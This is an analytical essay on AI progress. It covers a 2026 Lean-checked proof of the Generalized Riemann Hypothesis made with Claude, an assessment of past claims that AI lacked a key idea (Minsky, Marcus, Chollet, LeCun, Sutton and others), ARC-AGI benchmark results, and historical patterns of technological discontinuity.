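Alpöge set out to combine two ideas, one of which he describes as already new and shocking because it made a celebrated partial result very simple. He doesn't name it in that passage, but he probably meant OpenAI's determinant argument, since his timeline opens with it. If so, a rival company's model supplied part of the starting point.

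Alpöge had reasons to be generous in crediting Claude. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he published the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut, though he rejects the cynical interpretation of the timing. He also writes that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, so he may not be able to tell whether Claude's steps were new to mathematics or only to him.

### Reading the proof

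When the proof appeared, nobody could explain it from end to end. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude that was more than 250,000 pages long, and he chose not to publish it. The length overstates how much of the argument is new, because the Lean version had to prove every result it used that was not already in Mathlib, including earlier theorems that a journal article could cite.

Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof appeared to need the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last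 fifty years.

Volunteers began shortening the code at once and cut about a fifth of it in a few days, according to Dehaye (2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*), a mathematician who was working on a shorter version himself. On 25 November Anthropic, again using Claude, released a readable edition of 478,000 lines, less than 3 per cent of the original. Volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes over the next two days, but the length hardly changed. Dehaye suspects that small edits can no longer shorten it much and that a bigger step is now needed. He may be right, but two days is a short time to judge by.

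By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a 265-page guide to the proof with three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) describes the guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, as a work in progress. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. On 24 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Alpöge's sketch of the proof made no sense to experts, one of whom took it seriously only because of the Lean code. By 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne was giving a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

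De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people understanding, and that this one does not. The hypothesis has been shown to be true whether or not we call the result a proof. But their objection is relevant to what kind of progress this was, because mathematicians can't yet extract the ideas from the code and reuse them.

A separate proof by a person working without AI would show that AI was not necessary, and for a few hours such a proof seemed to exist. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo, a former Stanford student, in *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026). Vakil wrote that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had studied the draft for months and that it looked good so far. About eight hours later, he added that several people, using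 AI models, had reported problems in it.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (Persiflage 2026) writes that he had heard rumours since about 2017 that Masullo claimed to have solved several of the field's greatest problems, and that he doubted anything would come of them. He gives little weight to the AI objections, because chatbots often raise serious-sounding complaints about errors that are easy to fix, but he admits he could be wrong about the manuscript. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the 940-page draft is far from ready and has many problems. As of late November, the hypothesis therefore had one proof and was not a case of multiple discovery.

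### Ideas, compute, or ideas bought with compute

The six weeks between OpenAI's release and the finished proof resemble the months after Bednorz and Müller discovered the first copper-oxide superconductor. Number theorists had accumulated fifty years of theorems but lacked a few ideas about how to connect them. Once they had those ideas, progress was very fast. On this view, the hypothesis was insight-limited and the theorems were an overhang.

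OpenAI had published the determinant argument on 6 October. If only that idea had been missing, other number theorists should have been able to finish the proof with what they already had. The only person who did so in those six weeks was using an internal Anthropic model. Perhaps others would have finished it in a year, but the public idea alone does not explain the proof's speed.

The ten-year test is hard to apply in mathematics, because a complete enough account of the idea is already the proof. A fairer version would give number theorists in 2016 only Alpöge's four-page note. Experts in 2026 could not follow it, and Rubinstein's guide had thirteen gaps after two days, even with the Lean code and three AI systems. The note might have pointed people in the right direction, but they would have had years of work left, and some of the theorems they needed may not have existed yet.

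Other results from 2026 suggest that better models, more computing power and machine checking made the difference. In May an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluid flow, and the October release followed. These problems belong to quite different areas, so it would be a strange coincidence if each had needed its own idea and all the ideas had arrived within six months. Lean mattered too, because without it nobody would have had reason to trust 17 million lines that their author did not fully understand.

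Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, objected on 22 November to the idea that AI had solved the problem alone (Marcus 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*). He argued that current AI could not have done it without months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He added that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that hundreds of people or more wrote over several years, and that he had not yet heard of any new technique or concept in the proof.

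Quanta Magazine also judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Alpöge chose which ideas to combine, and that may be the hardest part to replace. His timeline for this argument covers six weeks, though he and Claude had worked together on other problems for longer. The other recent AI results needed far less help. Sumner, who was not a mathematician, mostly sent Claude encouraging messages, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres. Finding out whether Alpöge was essential or only saved time would require running the same model without him. Calegari doesn't know how much of the result to credit to Alpöge's skill with AI and how much to better models and more compute, but thinks it is "surely some of both".

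Compute may also have produced the ideas in the proof, so the two are not necessarily competing explanations. Anthropic paid for a day and a half of work by about 60 subagents, and the result contained what Maynard considered a real new idea. Claude's proposal for the length of the chain, which Alpöge found striking, also came from a model that a company had paid to train and run. Finding ideas has always taken work, and Bednorz and Müller spent more than two years on oxides that did not superconduct before they found one that did. They could not have quickly hired a thousand more researchers like themselves, but a company with enough chips can run more copies of a model that proposes ideas, tests them and discards the bad ones.

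If ingredients can produce insights, the two halves of the counterfactual test no longer give different answers the way they did for the atomic bomb. Scientists given isotope separation plants in 1935 would not have worked out what they were for. But if the models of November 2026 had been available some years earlier, people might well have proved the hypothesis sooner, even if nobody had told them which ideas to use. The lack of both an idea and the computing power to find it would then have held up the proof, and the more useful question is how much search the idea required.

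The ideas that AI found in 2026 fit Tao's expectation of a new connection between areas better than his expectation of a new type of mathematics. The August proof joined separate results about the zeros, the October proof linked familiar ideas that nobody had put together, and Alpöge started his by combining two ideas from a simplified problem. The full proof may contain something more original, but number theorists will have to read more of it to tell.

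How far the approach extends beyond mathematics depends partly on how easily people can check an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Marcus thinks they will not carry over easily, because formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and hard almost everywhere else. Both treat checking as the main limit, but they disagree about how much outside mathematics can be tested well enough. Experiments can measure how well a new method for training AI works, for example, but models have so far had little success at inventing one.

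## Claims that AI lacks one idea, and how they have fared

Gary Marcus's doubts about the Riemann proof belong to an old argument. Since the 1960s, prominent researchers have said that AI was missing something specific and would not get much further without it. If they have usually been right, one discovery could bring a jump in AI progress. Many of their claims are now old enough to check.

Each claim can be roughly scored by asking four questions. What did the critic say was missing? Did the critic name in advance a task that would test for it, and that the systems of the time failed? Has AI gained the ability since? If so, did it come from a new idea, more ingredients, or both? The last question matters most because critics can be right that something is missing but wrong about what would supply it.

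### Single-layer networks and hand-written common sense

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. In its simplest form, such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t. Suppose it has two inputs and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The weights would have to satisfy

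t ≥ 0, w₁ > t, w₂ > t, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The second and third conditions together make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the fourth cannot hold. No amount of training or computing power can change this. Minsky and Papert proved harder results of the same kind. For example, a perceptron can determine whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd only if at least one of its feature detectors takes input from every dot in the picture.

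A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could compute more, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they guessed that the extension would prove "sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used the missing method, backpropagation, to train small networks on these tasks. A computer from 1969 could have done the arithmetic, so only the idea had been missing.

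This claim has the most exact test and the clearest answer of any here. But passing the test did not make neural networks very useful, and image recognition still needed photographs and fast processors.

Douglas Lenat thought that AI lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people who have died stop buying things. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write this knowledge down as logical rules. He expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. He was mostly describing a missing ingredient, since the method was public and the work lay in writing many rules. An early estimate was that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. About three decades later, it held roughly 25 million rules and facts and had taken well over a thousand person-years, but it still could not learn from ordinary text on the scale Lenat had hoped.

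Training transformers on web text with enough computing power has produced language models that answer most everyday questions of this kind. Lenat was right that AI needed an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge, but wrong that people would have to write it out as logic, because they had already written most of it down for other reasons.

### Marcus and symbols

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that ordinary neural networks could not manipulate symbols, by which he meant applying a rule to any value at all, as algebra does with x. In one of his experiments, a small network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even and so ended in 0. Because the network had never seen a 1 in the last place, it copied 1111 incorrectly, whereas a person who had seen the same examples would copy it correctly. Marcus advocated hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols,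 as many researchers have since.

For about twenty years, he supported this mainly with examples of failure. In 2020, he showed that GPT-2 gave wrong answers when asked where someone's clothes were after they had been left at the dry cleaner. Larger models got many of his examples right, and he found new ones that they got wrong. This kind of exchange is hard to judge because neither side has said how many failures would settle it.

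In May 2022 Marcus was much more specific. He offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

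He would concede if AI managed three of the tasks. The last is closest to being achieved, since the Lean version of the Riemann proof had to include formal proofs of many earlier theorems. The kitchen task is probably furthest off.

Whether Marcus was right that hybrid systems were the solution depends on what counts as a hybrid. Today's best systems do combine networks with explicit symbols, since the networks write and run programs and send proofs to Lean. But the networks learned to write code from examples and then used ordinary software, whereas many advocates of hybrids had expected developers to build rules into the networks. Both sides can reasonably take credit, so this claim gets a half score.

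### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in 2019 that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can raise that skill with enough training data. He thought a test should instead measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he published a set of puzzles to do this, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as counting and movement, and no two puzzles share a rule. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, put the median time for a human attempt at 2.3 minutes. They stress that Chollet meant the puzzles to detect a bare minimum of the ability to learn new skills efficiently,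 and that passing would not show that AI had reached human level.

For five years, making language models larger barely raised their scores on the puzzles. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 170 times more computing. The version tested had trained on some of the public puzzles, which the rules allowed. Chollet had said that language models mostly retrieved memorised patterns, but he accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. He had been right that more pretraining alone would not be enough. The improvement came from reinforcement learning on long reasoning, which needed a strong base model.

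ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. Its makers removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute-force search, and most of the new ones combine several rules. OpenAI's o3 scored under 5 per cent. The best entry in that year's contest, which runs offline on limited hardware, scored 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25 per cent and that four teams passed 85 per cent.

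In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), one of the top-ranked entrants, credits the system's score of 87.22 per cent to many choices that complemented one another, which suggests that the large one-year jump did not come from somebody finding the missing idea. Frieder's agents wrote programs for each puzzle and tested them on the examples, and another agent checked and revised the results. The underlying language model, the public Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had 176 billion parameters. Fitting it onto four small graphics processors meant removing parts of it, storing many of the remaining numbers in three bits each, and retraining it to limit the damage. Much of the year's gain probably came from the quality of the public models that teams could start with.

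Very different methods also solve some of the ARC puzzles, so results on them do not identify one missing idea. Case and Danger wrote a solver with no neural network, which searches for the short program that best explains the examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 per cent, about seven points above that system's winning score, although the two results may come from different hidden puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on one graphics card in an hour and a half. It solved 44 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

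The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. Models did badly at first, partly because of the harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees and remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

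ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two arrangements for a newer model at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model could keep its reasoning, extra effort made almost no difference. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. NVIDIA (2026) had reported a similar gain in August, when its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent. This was a small overhang, in which the models already had most of the ability and needed only a modest change to their memory to use it. A sceptic could reply that the first arrangement measured the models unfairly, which would make the jump smaller than it looks.

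Chollet's claim scores well on the first three questions. He said what was missing, gave a test for it, and was right that the systems of 2019 would fail. Later systems gained the ability through both ideas and ingredients. The ideas were mostly ways for a model to reason for longer, write programs and remember what it had tried.

### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the convolutional networks behind AlexNet, thinks that language models lack a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can simulate actions and choose a good one.

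In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, such as a book, because he believed no text explains this. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering the question correctly. Their training text mostly ended in 2021, so they can hardly have learned the answer from people discussing his example. This prediction was wrong, and the ability came from larger models, more text and training on human feedback, without any of the methods LeCun favours.

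His general argument does not depend on the table, though. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he explains that predicting the next word is manageable because there are only so many words. Video is different. Even a tiny black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has

2^10,000 ≈ 10^3,010

possible versions, and most of the details that separate them are unpredictable. LeCun wants networks that first learn a simplified description of a scene and then make predictions within it. His design, called JEPA, trains the part that describes and the part that predicts together. The difficulty is to stop the network from giving every scene the same description, which would make prediction easy and useless.

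He also argues that data is not what is missing. The public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, and he says a child's visual system receives about as much in four years, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). The sum is easy to check. Four years contain roughly 16,000 waking hours, and if the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, that makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

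If a four-year-old understands the physical world better than a language model after taking in the same amount of data, then the model's learning method is worse, sight is a better kind of data than text, or both. LeCun thinks both are true, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against his argument. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and planned with them, which is close to his own definition of a world model. But the games are turn-based and have a limited number of states, and his argument predicts little trouble in such worlds. He has named harder tests. At RAISE, a technology conference, he said that there were still no domestic robots or cars that drive themselves everywhere, and that machines could not do what a cat can.

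LeCun had long advocated training networks to predict hidden parts of their input, but he has admitted he was surprised that this succeeded mainly in language. He told an audience at Brown that hoping to reach human-level intelligence with language models was "complete BS", and that within five years, at best, people might be convinced that they were on a good path. His narrow claim has failed, though his broad one is still open.

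### A builder of reasoning models changes course

Jerry Tworek, who helped build o1 and o3 at OpenAI, says that a model that fails has no good way to update what it knows, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. His work on those models gave him more reason than most to think that reinforcement learning had filled the last large gap. He would not call a system AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) unless it could get itself unstuck on a hard problem. He left OpenAI in January 2026, and his new company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

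Tworek's change of course is better evidence than a critic's opinion, because he had inside knowledge of what the method could do. But "getting unstuck" is an imprecise test, and on one reading models have already passed it. Claude found its August proof about the Riemann zeros after 650 failed ideas, with no change to its parameters. Tworek presumably wants learning that lasts beyond one problem, which this example does not demonstrate.

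### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. He thinks this may be why models do so well on tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

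Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors practised for millions of years. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, helped by a sense of how well the lesson is going, which today's models mostly lack.

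Sutskever comes close to claiming that AI has become insight-limited. In his account, 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could get predictable gains from more data and computing power. Now text is running out, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He adds that testing a new idea should not require the largest computers, since AlexNet used two graphics processors and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64.

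Patel objected that people recognised the transformer's importance only after others had tried it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Experiments on language models support the objection, since the transformer's lead over the LSTM was fairly small at low compute and grew as compute increased. A company with fifty promising ideas and little compute might not be able to tell which one mattered.

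Sutskever said he has an idea about how to fix generalisation but cannot discuss it, so nobody can check whether a later advance matches it. A fair test would be whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job from about as much practice as a person needs. He expects such a system in 5 to 20 years, and expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". In the year after the interview they did not peter out. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR's measurements have kept rising. Sutskever could point out that both depend heavily on tasks whose results can be checked quickly, and METR's finding that models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement fits his complaint. One year is too short to judge a forecast of this length.

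### Hassabis on one or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more cautious claim in January 2026, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). His candidates were learning that continues after release, better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can take in at once, and long-term planning. He said he would "probably" choose this view over the alternative, that scaling existing methods is enough. He was certain that large models would be at least a key component of AGI, and disagreed with LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

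His test for AGI requires a system to show all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the highest. Solving a conjecture would not be enough. The system would also have to propose an important one, produce a new theory as Einstein did with general relativity, or invent a new style of art. The Riemann proof does not meet that standard, because Riemann supplied the conjecture. He thought AGI was five to ten years away.

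The test for AGI is clear, but his claim about breakthroughs is much harder to score. If AGI arrives after ten medium-sized improvements in memory and planning, some people will call two of them the breakthroughs, and others will say that no breakthroughs were needed.

### Sutton and Javed on learning that never stops

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the missing piece is continual learning. A language model's parameters stay fixed after release. The model can take notes and read them later, but the network itself never improves with use.

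They think that more training beforehand cannot make up for this, because the world is far more complex than any machine in it. Any system has to use rough approximations, and it should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echoes. People could write a simulator to train it, but experts would first have to solve much of the problem themselves, which would be unnecessary if the drone learned from its own flights.

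The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on one new example damages what it already knew. Ordinary training changes each weight by

change = −(step size) × (slope of the error)

and typically gives every weight a similar step size. Sutton wants each weight to have its own, which the system would learn too. Most weights would have tiny steps and keep old knowledge safe, while a few would move quickly. For a slope of 0.5, a step size of 0.1 changes a weight by 0.05, while a step size of 0.0001 changes it by 0.00005. His second remedy is to keep adding new units with random weights, so that the network does not run out of fresh material to learn with. He and his colleagues published a version of this, called continual backpropagation, in *Nature*, in 2024.

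Sutton hopes for far better continual learning within "the next couple years". The pair's larger target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses. Sutton reckons that hardware efficiency will improve a hundredfold in five to ten years if it doubles every 18 months. Ten years would give that, but five would give only tenfold:

2^(120 ÷ 18) ≈ 100, and 2^(60 ÷ 18) ≈ 10

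Sutton's claim is really about several ideas. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), which describes his overall design, lists continual learning alongside world models, planning, and abstractions that the system creates for itself. Notes on the design by the blogger galtay record Sutton's estimate of progress on each step. He thought some steps would be finished if continual learning worked, and for another he had many ideas but no specific proposal.

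Patel, who also interviewed Sutton, summarises Sutton's case in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton argues that language models cannot learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture, which will make the present approach obsolete. In a later reply, Patel argues that learning by imitation and learning from experience complement each other, so today's models could be the starting point.

The ARC-AGI-3 entries bear on this because the games require learning on the spot. Frieder's agents wrote confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts into files and read them later, without changing their weights during a game. That worked for a game lasting hours, but it might not for a job lasting years. One test would be to give the same job to two copies of a model, one that updates its weights and one that only keeps notes, and compare them after six months. If the copy that updates its weights were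 much better at the job and had lost none of its other skills, Sutton and Javed would have a strong case.

Patel's notes contain another possible test, closer to Hassabis's point. On this view, a model trained only on text from before 1900 should not be able to discover relativity. But far less text survives from before 1900 than modern models train on, so the model might fail only because it had too little data.

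### The claim that scale is enough

Sutton also wrote the best-known argument on the other side, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which looks back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built in what people knew about the problem, which helped at first. But general methods that could use growing amounts of computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did better.

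The essay named no test in advance, but later results have mostly supported it. Language models overtook systems built on hand-written grammar and facts, and DeepSeek succeeded with a plain form of reinforcement learning where its more elaborate attempts had failed. Sutton calls language models both a good and a bad example of the essay's argument. They gained enormously from computing power, but they learn from text that people wrote, and he expects the supply of that text to hold them back.

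Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" says that AI needs clever algorithms that improve with more computing power, though people often take it to mean that AI needs no new ideas. The stronger view is that scaling known methods will be enough. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote on social media that the game was over and that everything now depended on scale. His list of what remained included more efficient models, smarter memory and innovative data. Almost any later advance would fit on that list, so this version of the claim can hardly be proved wrong.

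A narrower version, that larger models trained on more text would be enough, has held up poorly. GPT-4o scored low on competition mathematics and ARC-AGI-1, and scores jumped only with reasoning models. The claim that known methods are enough has held up well if those methods include reinforcement learning on written reasoning, whose parts researchers had published by 2022. The scaling laws, the most exact claim on this side, correctly predicted how the loss would fall as compute grew, but not which abilities would come with a lower loss.

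In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The report included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question did not define current approaches, though, and people who thought of pretraining alone may have answered differently from people who counted reasoning models. The survey also did not measure whether respondents believed that AI lacked one idea, several ideas, or only better engineering. And academics may be more sceptical than the people who train the largest models, who have a financial interest in the opposite answer.

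### How far to trust the scores

| Claim | Test named in advance? | Has the ability arrived? | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert: single layers are not enough | Yes, exact | Yes | A new idea |
| Lenat: AI needs hand-written common sense | Loosely | Mostly | Text, compute and the transformer |
| Marcus: AI needs symbols | Only from 2022 | Partly | Both |
| Chollet: AI cannot learn new tasks efficiently | Yes | Yes, on his puzzles | Both |
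| LeCun: AI needs world models | Yes, for the table | Yes for the table, open for robots | More text and compute, human feedback |
| Tworek: AI cannot learn from failure | Loosely | Open | |
| Sutskever: AI generalises badly | No | Open | |
| Hassabis: one or two breakthroughs remain | For AGI only | Open | |
| Sutton and Javed: AI must keep learning | Loosely | Open | |
| More pretraining is enough | No | No | |

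The critics were usually right about what the systems of their day could not do. Of the gaps they identified, only Minsky and Papert's closed because of a single idea. Lenat and LeCun, and to some extent Marcus, wanted a different kind of system from the one that eventually gained the ability they said was missing.

These ten claims come from well-known people and were chosen because they are still discussed, so the proportions mean little. Claims about a missing idea that was found soon afterward tend to be forgotten, and including them would raise the share of claims that were right. The open claims also can't be counted as wrong yet, as older claims can.

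The tests also change. ARC Prize says openly that its benchmarks must advance as AI does, and Case and Danger expect a fourth version about open-ended invention. Such changes can be honest even if they look like moving the goalposts, since Chollet never said that the first puzzles would be the last. The fair approach is to score each version separately and count a new test only against systems that came after it.

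Publishing a test can also spoil it. Sutskever pointed out that developers add training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. An ability gained this way may not extend far beyond the test. A test can understate ability too, as when a poor harness made models look much worse at ARC-AGI-3 than they were.

Financial interests may bias the unresolved claims on both sides. LeCun's company has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, and Sutskever's has raised $3 billion to pursue his own ideas. Sutton, Javed and Tworek have also founded companies on the premise that something is missing. Companies that sell large models have the opposite interest, though Hassabis, who runs research at one of them, leans towards the view that breakthroughs are still needed.

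The hardest part of judging these claims is crediting an advance to one cause. GPT-6 Astra is a neural network that learned mostly from scale, reasons because of reinforcement learning, writes its own symbolic rules, and does far better when it can remember its reasoning. Marcus, Chollet, LeCun and Sutton could each say it partly confirms their views.

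## What the cases share, and what surveys of many inventions add

The table compares the seven cases, since seeing similar advances together makes it easier to judge what caused each one. The times in brackets show how long the result took after the idea or ingredient arrived.

| Result | Main idea | Last ingredient | Jump | Others close | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | Three-axis control, 1902 (1 year) | Light petrol engines, about 1900 (3 years) | None clear in 1903; 351 years across the Atlantic in 1919 | Santos-Dumont, three years later | Airspeed record rose 16 mph a year |
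| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Fission, 1938 (6½ years) | Uranium-235 and plutonium, 1945 (months) | About 7,000 years in power per weight | Britain and Germany had physicists but no plants | Far larger bombs within ten years |
| Copper-oxide superconductors, 1986–87 | Testing copper oxides, late 1985 (weeks) | The materials, by 1979 (7 years) | 26 years, then 140 | Hundreds of laboratories within months | 5.7 K a year until 1993, then almost none |
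| AlexNet, 2012 | Trained convolutional networks, 1989 (23 years) | Photographs and fast chips, about 2010 (2 years) | 3–6 years | Nine teams beat it a year later | Error fell from 16.4 to 3.6 per cent in three years |
| Transformer language models, 2018 | Transformer, 2017 (1 year) | Compute, still growing | About 3 years of growth in compute | Rivals adopted the design within about a year | Lead over the LSTM grew with compute |
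| Reasoning models, 2024 | Training on successful reasoning, 2022 (2 years) | Strong base models, about 2023 (18 months) | About 15 months ahead of trend by early 2026 | Three other laboratories within four months | Time horizons doubled every 3–4 months instead of every 6–7 |
| Riemann proof, 2026 | Determinant argument, October 2026 (6 weeks) | Models of 2026 (months) | No trend; about 9 years ahead of forecasts | Nobody by late November | Too early to tell |

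In six of the seven cases, the result came within about two years of whichever arrived last, the idea or the ingredient. Language models are the exception, because the compute they needed became available over years. The pattern in the other six is partly a product of hindsight, since historians choose the "last ingredient" after they know the date of the result, and choose the one that seems to explain it. The pattern would be stronger evidence if someone had named the ingredient beforehand.

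The size of the jump has little to do with whether the insight or the ingredients came last. The materials for the atomic bomb took more than six years to arrive, and the bomb made the largest jump in the table. AlexNet also depended on ingredients that arrived late, but it put its field only a few years ahead. Rivals caught up within months when the ingredients were cheap or already in place, as they were for copper-oxide superconductors and reasoning models.

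Progress usually sped up after a major advance, at least for a while. According to AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, nuclear weapons went from bulky 25-kiloton devices to 15-kiloton artillery shells and 25-megaton bombs in less than ten years. The essay describes similar accelerations after many other advances, but notes that computer chips improved smoothly through several changes in underlying technology.

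One reader of that essay objected that anybody can find a smooth curve or a jump by choosing the right measure and period. The seven cases partly support this. The bomb was thousands of years ahead in power per kilogram but not clearly ahead in power per dollar. Applying one method to many trends leaves less room for such choices, though somebody still has to choose the trends.

### Thirty-eight trends

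Seven famous successes are also a poor guide to how often jumps happen, since people remember them partly because they seemed sudden. AI Impacts measured 38 trends across 21 subjects, including bridges, ships, explosives and chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Of the 88 such discontinuities, 39 equalled a century or more.

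Many of these come from sparse or irregular data. Only ten events produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress that also clearly broke an established trend. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend.

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its figures are not estimates for technology in general. It gathered candidates from its own knowledge, online searches and people who answered a bounty in 2015, and it treats its results as a loose upper bound. Three of its ten clear jumps, the Atlantic flight of 1919, the atomic bomb and the yttrium superconductor, are also among the seven cases.

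The most interesting result is how much depends on the kind of measure:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Jump of 10+ years | Jump of 100+ years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Ship size | 16 | 81% | 69% | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 50% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Product performance | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 33% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Other | Book production, deaths from syphilis | 8 | 13% | 13% | 0.6 |

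A feature is something desirable that is not the main point of the product. Shipowners want to carry goods and passengers at a profit, and size helps only up to a point. Someone willing to give up the profit can therefore build a ship far larger than any other. Isambard Kingdom Brunel did this with the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. Jumps in performance are harder to get this way, because everybody in the business is already trying to improve performance.

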